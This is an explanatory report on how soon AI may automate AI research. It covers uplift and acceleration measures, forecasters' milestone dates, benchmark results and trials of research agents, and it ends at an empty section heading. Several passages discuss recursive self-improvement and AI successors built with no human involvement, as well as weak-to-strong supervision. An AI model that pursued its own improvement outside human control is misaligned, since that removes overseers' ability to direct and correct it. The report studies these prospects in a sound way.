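# How close is human-level automation of AI research? Why AI labs and forecasters disagree, and what evidence would move them

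## AI research as work, and the dispute over automating it

AI research, often called AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes inventing training methods, writing code, gathering data, running the computers that train models, and testing the trained models. Leading AI companies now do a growing share of this work with their own AI systems, mostly agents. Agents carry out tasks in many steps with limited human help, using tools such as a code editor.

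Some people who study this trend expect AI systems to take over nearly all of AI research within a few years (the short-timeline view), while others expect that to take much longer or to stall partway (the long-timeline view). The question matters outside the companies because of a 1964 idea from I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, that an "intelligence explosion" follows once people build a machine smarter than themselves. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) starts from Good's idea and describes two reactions to the AI tools now in use at the labs. Some observers see the start of a self-improving loop, while others see something closer to spreadsheets replacing paper. The two groups can look at the same facts and still misunderstand each other, partly because "automation" and "speed-up" each have several meanings.

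### One experiment in six phases

Economists usually study automation by breaking a job into tasks. In the United States they rely on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations, but its entries are too coarse for AI research. One task it lists for the closest occupation is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which fits almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty more specific tasks, grouped into six phases. The summaries below follow OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses the same six phases to sort the work of the company's own agents.

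| Phase | What it contains | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | what to work on, what to continue, where resources go | scientific |
| Design | research ideas and engineering specifications | scientific |
| Build | code and datasets | engineering |
| Run | training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | engineering |
| Analyse | experiments, models, deployment, outside work | mixed |
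| Communicate | findings, feedback, status, decisions | mixed |

The last column adapts Toner and colleagues' distinction between research scientists and research engineers. They count analyzing results as engineering but list interpreting unexpected results among the scientist's tasks, so "mixed" seems a fairer label for analysis.

A small experiment shows how the phases fit together. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) presented eight researchers with the task of replacing an existing model's attention mechanism with sparse attention, training the model a little further and measuring how well it does. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each piece of a text to the others, and the computing power it needs rises steeply as texts get longer. Sparse attention needs less because it relates each piece to only some of the others.

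Suppose a researcher at a large lab wants to try it. She first has to decide that cheaper handling of long texts deserves two weeks and a slice of the lab's chips, when a colleague wants the same chips for something else. Then she designs the test. She picks which pieces of text may relate to which, guesses that the model will lose little accuracy, and settles in advance how large a loss would count as failure. In the build phase she or an agent rewrites the attention code, loads the existing model and prepares the training texts. The run phase begins when the job goes onto the cluster, where someone has to watch the error curve, notice when a chip fails and restart from the last good save. (Across a whole company, this phase also takes in the upkeep of large clusters and of the service that customers use.)

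If the modified model performs clearly worse, either sparse attention does not suit it or the code has a bug, which may not trigger an error message. One of Owen's interviewees raised this worry about agents, asking whether a researcher learns anything about a method when an agent tries it and fails. Once the researcher has worked out what the result means, she tells the team in charge of the next big model. That team decides whether to try the change at scale, and the cycle starts again.

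People in the field use "research judgement", or "taste", to mean choosing the problem, knowing which results to trust and giving up on a bad approach. This judgement matters a great deal but takes little time. Owen's interviewees described forming hypotheses as vital but quick, while coding and debugging took up their time. They disagreed about how much of the job the sparse-attention experiment represents. One had spent at least a month on variants of it, while another estimated that it would take hours or days of a project lasting several months. An AI system could in principle do the work that fills most of a researcher's hours while making very few of her decisions.

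### Three meanings of automation

Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that speeds up the work, and they explicitly do not distinguish between helping researchers and replacing them. That definition is reasonable for a broad survey but too loose for judging a forecast, because it covers three claims of very different strength.

An AI system can help a researcher, for example by finding a bug in attention code she wrote. It can do a task alone, so that she describes the change and an agent returns working code or even a finished training run. Or it can replace the job, so that the lab no longer needs anyone in her post for any of the six phases.

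Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5. At 0 AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is an occasional convenience. At 2 it "assists" while a human drives, and at 3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks under close direction. At 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. At 5 it is "autonomous", doing the task end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. They also don't measure whether AI could replace a whole job, since each applies to a single task. Somebody has to notice any task missing from the list, and some tasks may disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of the memo that summarises key takeaways, which AI systems might never need to write if they can share findings some other way.

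This scale makes the companies' own terms easier to interpret. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says that Claude "leads" a share of its research, and ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) makes clear that humans still supervise this work. OpenAI's "research intern" is a system that does well-defined research tasks, while people direct it, set the priorities, and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal, the "automated AI researcher", would advance AI research, also under human supervision. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone called the automated coder, a system that can take over the coding work of AI research, which is most of the build phase and some of the run phase.

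OpenAI also compares the hours its agents run with the hours its staff work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this comparison shows how much work the company hands to agents, but not how many researchers those agents could replace.

### Measuring speed and ability

Uplift is how many times more a person gets done with AI tools than without them. A researcher who finishes in one week what used to take her three has an uplift of three. Kwa, a researcher at the AI-testing non-profit METR, defines researcher uplift as the factor by which someone's total effective output rises (Kwa 2026), so it covers all of their work, not just the tasks AI speeds up. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it three times as fast, but the rest of her work goes no faster, her uplift is only 1.5.

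Some of the extra output may also have little value. METR (2026) therefore asked about "speed" and "value" separately in a survey of how people use AI tools, defining value as what the respondent, the team or its leadership would find valuable. For example, an agent that draws forty unneeded charts would score high on speed but low on value.

Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier period. If a lab's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20, the acceleration is two. If they still gain 10 points a year, they are improving without accelerating. Epoch AI looks for acceleration by fitting a straight line to past scores and comparing it with lines that bend.

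The two numbers can differ widely, because researchers' labour is only one ingredient of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the chain. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and through larger training runs. Finding better algorithms takes labour, but it also takes computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. So take an uplift of nine at a lab whose supply of chips grows as before:

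- Algorithmic discovery goes √9 = 3 times as fast.
- If better algorithms supplied half of past progress, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, capabilities as a whole improve (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 times as fast.

A ninefold uplift thus produces a twofold acceleration, though this result assumes equal weights, and different weights would change it. Cotra adds that faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. She compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because ten people don't get ten times as much done per hour as one.

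A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes. METR devised the measure, and forecasters like it because they can extend the trend. Writers at Epoch AI object that the underlying tasks leave out much of what makes research hard. A task might involve adjusting a small, old model, whereas a researcher may have to coordinate five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear test of success.

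The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score. It can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if the old one scores near zero on every hard test and the new one gets full marks on every easy test, because the models in between link them. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which can include models it has not released.

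Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training their own successors, which then do the same. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a lab handing much of its coding and experiments to one model, so that the next arrives sooner and does even more of the work, and the one after that arrives sooner still. ABC News notes that some companies count any contribution from AI to improving models, while others count only a fully autonomous process. The looser definition covers a practice that is already years old, since John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the outlet that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. According to The Decoder, Anthropic treats full recursive self-improvement as one of three possible futures. In another, the trend stalls, which the company thinks is unlikely. In the third, efficiency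 keeps rising while humans keep control of the direction, and Anthropic believes it is on this path.

### Weighing an observation

A high score or a large uplift may fit both views of the future. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one view over the other. It is the probability of the observation if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. Suppose an agent takes a research project from first idea to sound conclusion with no human help, and that this had a 60% chance of happening by now if the short-timeline view is right and a 20% chance if the long-timeline view is right. The likelihood ratio is 60 / 20 = 3, so anyone who accepts those figures should multiply their earlier odds in favor of the short-timeline view by three.

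Someone who gave the short-timeline view a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, moves to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Someone who began at 80%, or 4 to 1, moves to 12 to 1, or about 92%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, and they still disagree. If both views had given the event a 60% chance, the ratio would be 1 and neither person should change their estimate, however impressive the agent's work was.

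### Who takes part

OpenAI and Anthropic are both parties to the dispute and the main suppliers of evidence. They hold the usage logs and the unreleased models, and Toner and colleagues complain that outsiders depend on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Both also have commercial reasons to impress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, but also that its chief executive has called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI writes that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome it should pursue. These statements are reasons not to dismiss everything the companies publish as advertising.

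METR, based in Berkeley, tests AI systems and reviews companies' claims about risk. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR's investigators access to internal data but kept the right to redact what they published. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes the ECI, promises in *Making sense of AI* to study facts without an agenda. Its list of research tasks appeared in a newsletter that Epoch AI says represents only its authors' views.

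Other participants specialise in prediction. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that extended METR's time-horizon trend to estimate when AI systems would outdo human coders. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people whose earlier forecasts were unusually accurate. Metaculus is a website that combines probability estimates posted by its members.

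Affiliation is a poor guide to what these people think. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but went further than the company in finding it plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. Within METR, Kwa warns that colleagues disagree with his note, and Cotra presents her reading as hers alone.

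The individual sceptics are just as hard to sort. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, written around the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, quotes Ege Erdil, who doubted that automating research effort would by itself bring enormous gains in capability. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that makes training data for the full automation of software engineering. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton professor, has argued that the need for real-world data will hold AI systems back. On the other side, Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion at the non-profit Forethought, names limited computing power as the strongest objection to it. Some independent forecasters expect automation sooner than parts of the labs' own documents suggest.

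## What labs and forecasters are predicting

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project, which sells no AI models, expects a stronger system in 2027. Among the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was 2050. Much of the gap between these dates comes from large differences in what the milestones require.

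### Milestones within AI research

The least demanding milestone is OpenAI's research intern, an AI that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached it.

OpenAI's next goal is less specific. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards a system that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) That wording could describe a system that contributes a little or a great deal. March 2028 is also a target, and a company can sensibly set a target it has only an even chance of meeting.

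The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines its automated coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a lower bar than needing no human coders, because the engineers can still be useful as long as the AI tools are worth more to the company. The milestone is also hard to rank against OpenAI's automated AI researcher, which has to do more than write code but has people supervising it.

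Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate when the automated coder will arrive in several ways. Their simplest method extends the growth of coding uplift. More exactly, it extends the part of uplift above 1, since an uplift of 1 means no gain at all. Kokotajlo's inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

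- log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings
- 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months, which leads from August 2026 to May 2028

Small changes to the inputs change the date a lot. With a present uplift of 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029. With an uplift of 2 that doubles every ten months, it gives early 2030. Kokotajlo also weighs other methods, and his overall median in August was November 2027. The group had previously relied on METR's time horizons alone, but nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

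In November the group turned to a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Everyone in the group now thinks SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

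METR's report of 5 November changed their minds most. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

They then estimated the arrival of SAR again by several routes:

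- If research judgement keeps improving at the recent pace, with no further speed-up, SAR arrives in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs.
- Extending the trend in self-reported uplift gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's chart of how much of its research sits at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate for November. The date moves later if the runs must also match a slower pace in May.

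This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because most of the routes start from data about one company, Anthropic. The forecasters also wrote the post in a hurry and warn that it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

Others drew similar conclusions from METR's report, but with less confidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. In another post, he quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and concluded that the company's research could "plausibly" be almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

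Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, sets no date for full recursive self-improvement and calls it "not inevitable". The company does project that in 2027 AI systems could handle tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend in task length holds. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, put the chance of an AI successor being built with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028.

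Clark's milestone and SAR overlap but are not the same. A successor system built with no human involvement would meet Clark's definition even if it fell short of the best human researchers. A system that outperformed those researchers but still needed people to repair the cluster would meet the definition of SAR but not Clark's. The two are still close enough to compare, and the independent forecasters gave higher odds for 2027 in November than Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had given in May.

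### Milestones that reach other work

The AI Futures Project's highest milestone here is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a system better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and so able to automate all white-collar work. Its forecasters give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, expects a similar system, which he calls "broadly superhuman AI", around the end of 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*. It would be at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field, including filmmaking and politics. Lin offered this as a personal forecast, not the company's.

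The Forecasting Research Institute's panel counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that could run all six phases of AI research without help, and could replace OpenAI's entire research staff, would still fail this test if it were a worse psychotherapist than a very good human one. A panelist can therefore expect SAR in 2028 and AGI in 2050 without contradicting herself, if she thinks AI will take that long to reach this standard in the remaining occupations.

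AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. The question included physical tasks, so it set a higher bar than the panel's. The survey asked other respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap is a good reason to distrust the precision of either date, and the survey is also very old for this field.

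Metaculus runs two questions that people often quote as AGI forecasts. The "weakly general AI" question requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The "first general AI system" question requires a harder Turing test, exams in many subjects, programming problems and a robotics task, in which the system assembles a complicated model car from written instructions. Neither question requires the system to do research. A lab could automate all its research before any system could assemble the car, so these dates can't be placed in an ordering by research ability.

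The table below orders the milestones from least to most demanding, as far as they can be ranked, with Metaculus at the end. The ranges for the automated coder run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so each forecaster gives an 80% chance that the date falls within their range.

| Milestone | Who | Date or probability | Conditions | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern | OpenAI | Reached, by its own measurements | People direct the work | Sept 2026 |
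| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues | Median Nov 2027 (Jan 2027 to Apr 2030) | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | Aug 2026 |
| Automated coder | Halstead, same post | Median Jan 2029 (Jan 2027 to Jan 2050) | Same | Aug 2026 |
| Automated coder | Lifland, same post | Median Jan 2030 (June 2027 to Oct 2070) | Same | Aug 2026 |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | Target of March 2028 | People supervise | Sept 2026 |
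| SAR | Lifland and colleagues | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Nov 2026 |
| SAR | Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None given | Nov 2026 |
| AI successor built without humans | Jack Clark | About 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | None reported | May 2026 |
| AGI: beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | 80% before 2100; median 2050 | The median assumes arrival before 2100 | Apr–May 2026 |
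| Broadly superhuman AI | Tao Lin, in The Free Press Journal | Around the end of 2027 | Personal forecast | 2026 |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Nov 2026 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | AI Impacts' survey | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption | 2023 |
| Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI Impacts' survey | 50% by 2116 | Same | 2023 |
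| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus | Aug 2028 | None | July 2026 |
| "First general AI system" | Metaculus | Oct 2032 | None | July 2026 |

The central dates for milestones within AI research all fall between 2027 and 2030, from both labs and outsiders. Nearly all the later dates are for milestones that include other occupations or physical work. Some of this agreement probably comes from who chooses to publish a forecast, since several prominent sceptics criticise other people's dates without offering their own.

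The ranges also make the camps less distinct. Lifland helps run the group best known for predicting an intelligence explosion in 2027, yet in August he gave a 10% chance that even the automated coder would arrive after October 2070. METR's report will have changed that number, but his August forecast was far from certain.

The AI Futures Project's forecast assumed that nobody would slow down AI development, so if the labs do slow down and SAR has not appeared by 2029, the forecast will not have failed. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call for a slowdown from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it.

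Some of the most alarming recent statements are about AI's consequences, which depend on security and how people respond as well as on what AI can do. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very many people or someone overthrows the government. The magazine calls this timing an outlier and says that most people in AI safety expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. The table leaves out Christiano's remark because it doesn't imply a date for SAR or AGI.

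### Converting the panel's forecast

People often shorten the panel's result to "experts expect AGI in 2050". The panelists actually answered two questions. Their median probability that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100 was 80%. Supposing that this happens, their median year was 2050. To get the chance of AGI by 2050, multiply the chance that it comes before 2100 at all by the chance that it comes by 2050 if it does:

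P(by 2050) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The panel's figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That happens after 2050, but the two medians aren't enough to determine how much later.

The 40% is approximate because each median comes from a whole panel, and the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Imagine a panel of three:

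| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Chloe | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The median is 80% in the first column and 50% in the second, as with the real panel. Multiplying those medians gives 40%, but the median of the three overall forecasts is Ben's 25%. With other answers, the product of the medians could be too low instead of too high. The correct method is to multiply each panelist's two numbers and then take the median, which requires the individual answers.

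The question asks when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, and experts may argue for years about a system that already meets the definition. A panelist who expects a long argument should give a later date than when she thinks AGI will arrive.

### The disagreement that remains

TED-AI and the panel's AGI are the most comparable milestones, because both cover intellectual work in general. A system better than top experts at virtually all tasks would almost certainly also beat the 90th-percentile professional, so TED-AI is the harder milestone, and a consistent forecaster should give AGI at least as high a probability by any date. Yet Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The gap would be wider if both forecasts used the same definition.

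Other differences explain some of the 22-year gap but seem unlikely to explain all of it. The panelists answered in April and May, before METR's report, and they may have allowed for slowdowns and for delays in reaching agreement.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, says the main dispute is over the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to TED-AI. He had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but has since become less comfortable with that view. In his account, the AI Futures Project's model treats TED-AI as another AI research milestone, so anything that brings SAR closer also brings TED-AI closer. People with long timelines usually reject that link because they think an SAR would still have to wait for outside inputs, such as data on how people do other kinds of work. METR studied only research inside Anthropic, so its report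 contains no evidence on this point and gives no reason to change their minds to people who, before November, already expected a long wait. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

The date of SAR itself is also in dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasters rely too heavily on benchmarks, where a computer can mark each answer right or wrong. He cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would imply. Anthropic concedes that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, but it doubts that progress will stall because every ability it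 can measure has kept improving along the same curve.

The probabilities in these two disputes multiply, as some invented percentages show. Someone who gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and, if it does, gives TED-AI a 70% chance of following before the year ends has a 49% chance of TED-AI before 2028, near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. Someone else might give SAR a 45% chance, which fits Mowshowitz's "not so far under" half, but give TED-AI only a 10% chance of following that quickly, which comes to less than 5%. (Mowshowitz would not choose the 10% himself, since he expects SAR to lead to TED-AI fast.) Two people can therefore nearly agree about the automation of AI research and still differ tenfold on how likely AI is to outdo experts in every other office job by the end of next year.

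## Which parts of AI research agents can do

Today's AI agents do research best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. They do worse when they have to decide for themselves what to try, or judge whether they have found anything. How soon a superhuman AI researcher could arrive depends partly on these weaknesses.

### Tasks with a fixed target

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well AI systems do technical work, and Anthropic uses it to track its own models' progress. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a 50% time horizon of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours.

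METR stopped there because its tasks had become too easy. To find a 50% horizon, it needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them. If a model passes most of the longest tasks in the suite, its horizon is longer than those tasks, and the estimate depends on a handful of results. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Models with true horizons of 20 hours and 100 hours could get similar scores. Replacing the tasks is slow, because METR has to know how long each one takes a skilled person, and a 50-hour task takes more than a working week.

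Some benchmarks have reached the same ceiling, while others still have room for higher scores. All four results below are Anthropic's own measurements. The trade magazine R&D World reported the last one when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026.

| Test | What the AI system has to do | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix a reported bug in a real codebase so that the project's own tests pass | Low single digits | Near the maximum, two years later |
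| CORE-Bench | Rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm its results | About 20% in 2024 | Near the maximum, 15 months later |
| Training-code test | Make code that trains a small model run faster | About 3× in May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | About 52× in April 2026 (Mythos Preview) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out multi-step tasks from scientific research | 24.7% (Claude Fable 5) | 52.6% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

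The SWE-bench row is somewhat suspect. In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version, and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI now rates that version "Flawed". CORE-Bench is closer to research, but the published paper being reproduced already describes what to run and what the results should be.

Terminal-Bench-Science covers science in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI research. Anthropic puts the standard error of each score at 3.5 to 4.5 points, so the 28-point gain between the two Fable models is far too large to be due to chance. Chance could easily explain the gap between Claude Opus 5 (29.0%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (22.4%).

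Anthropic runs the training-code test whenever it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it, and tries again. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4× speed-up. A 52× speed-up is equivalent to almost three successive 4× speed-ups, and the later ones are probably much harder because the obvious inefficiencies have already been removed.

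Anthropic warns against reading 52× as the gain on a real training run, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The comparisons between models, and with the human, are more informative. They support Anthropic's description of Claude as "superhuman" at this one step, although the human comparison would be fairer if it included what a person could reach in a week.

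Agents have beaten human experts at similar tasks elsewhere. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions wins at optimising small, GPT-2-level models and at improving the software that runs automated experiments. In all of these tasks the agent can measure its own progress, so it can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that raise its score, a method known as hill-climbing. But there is no score to raise until someone has chosen the hypotheses and decided what evidence would settle the question, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that hill-climbing doesn't help an agent make those choices.

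*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader criticism that benchmarks may not reflect how far labs have automated their work. It proposes tracking other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital (mostly computers) rather than wages.

### Whole research projects

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, shared findings with each other and tried again.

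The measure of success had a floor and a ceiling. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did alone, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap that it recovers:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 60% of test questions answered correctly and the ceiling is 80%. Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap in about a week, which would be a score of 64.6% in this example. The agents recovered 97% of the gap, which would be a score of 79.4%.

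The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people each working an ordinary week would put in about 80. The agents used roughly $18,000 of computing power, or about $22 an hour. The difference in hours makes the contest uneven as a test of skill, but a lab deciding how to staff a project might not care, since it can start more agents whenever it has the chips.

Anthropic's own caveats matter more. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the agents may have found something that works mainly in the small set-up they were optimising. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic describes the project as "open-ended", whereas Kirgis and colleagues list it among tasks that a computer can verify. Both descriptions are fair, because the definition of success was fixed but nobody told the agents how to close the gap.

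When the definition of success is also open, somebody has to judge the result. Some developers have sent papers by AI systems to conferences for blind peer review. The Japanese company Sakana AI entered three in a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. This is weak evidence, because peer review is noisy. The NeurIPS conference has twice given the same papers to two separate committees, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a rerun. Developers can also submit many papers and report only those accepted. If ten poor papers each had an independent 20% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

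Kirgis and colleagues ran a more demanding test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public. One paper was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables is given data unlike what it has seen before. Each group wrote down its central question for the agent without hinting at promising approaches. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model credit, time on GPUs (the chips that run AI experiments) and full web access. The researchers then graded the paper it wrote as they would a conference submission.

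The agent handled the engineering without help, apart from one software bug that the organisers had to patch. It ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken GPU set-ups and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the original researchers. Its first hypotheses resembled their early ideas. But the researchers rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6.

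The agents ran into trouble soon after they had those reasonable ideas. In the personas run, the agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. In the tables run, it tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that the model contained no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the agents always began with their most ambitious hypothesis, gave up on it after a small, weak experiment, and then did the same with the next one. Suppose each experiment has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect. An agent that tests three correct hypotheses and drops each after one failed experiment will discard all three about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) and be left with a more modest one.

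The agents could get feedback from AI reviewers, but it didn't make their papers good enough. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

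Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented data. In one run, an agent tested a rival method, and the result overturned the agent's own main claim. In the other, the agent caught a statistical error behind an apparent reversal of its results. One agent also found that training a model only on the *style* of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely, although training it narrowly on the answers themselves can. This result interested the original authors.

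Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred answers to the research question. But the scores were so low that a slightly more lenient reviewer would not have changed the verdict. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced similar failures. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the study's findings about mid-2026 agents may already understate what newer agents can do.

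Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict the results. The median forecast was a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", so they thought rejection was more likely. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, and it didn't. The engineering result was therefore more surprising and should change opinions more.

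### Everyday work inside the labs

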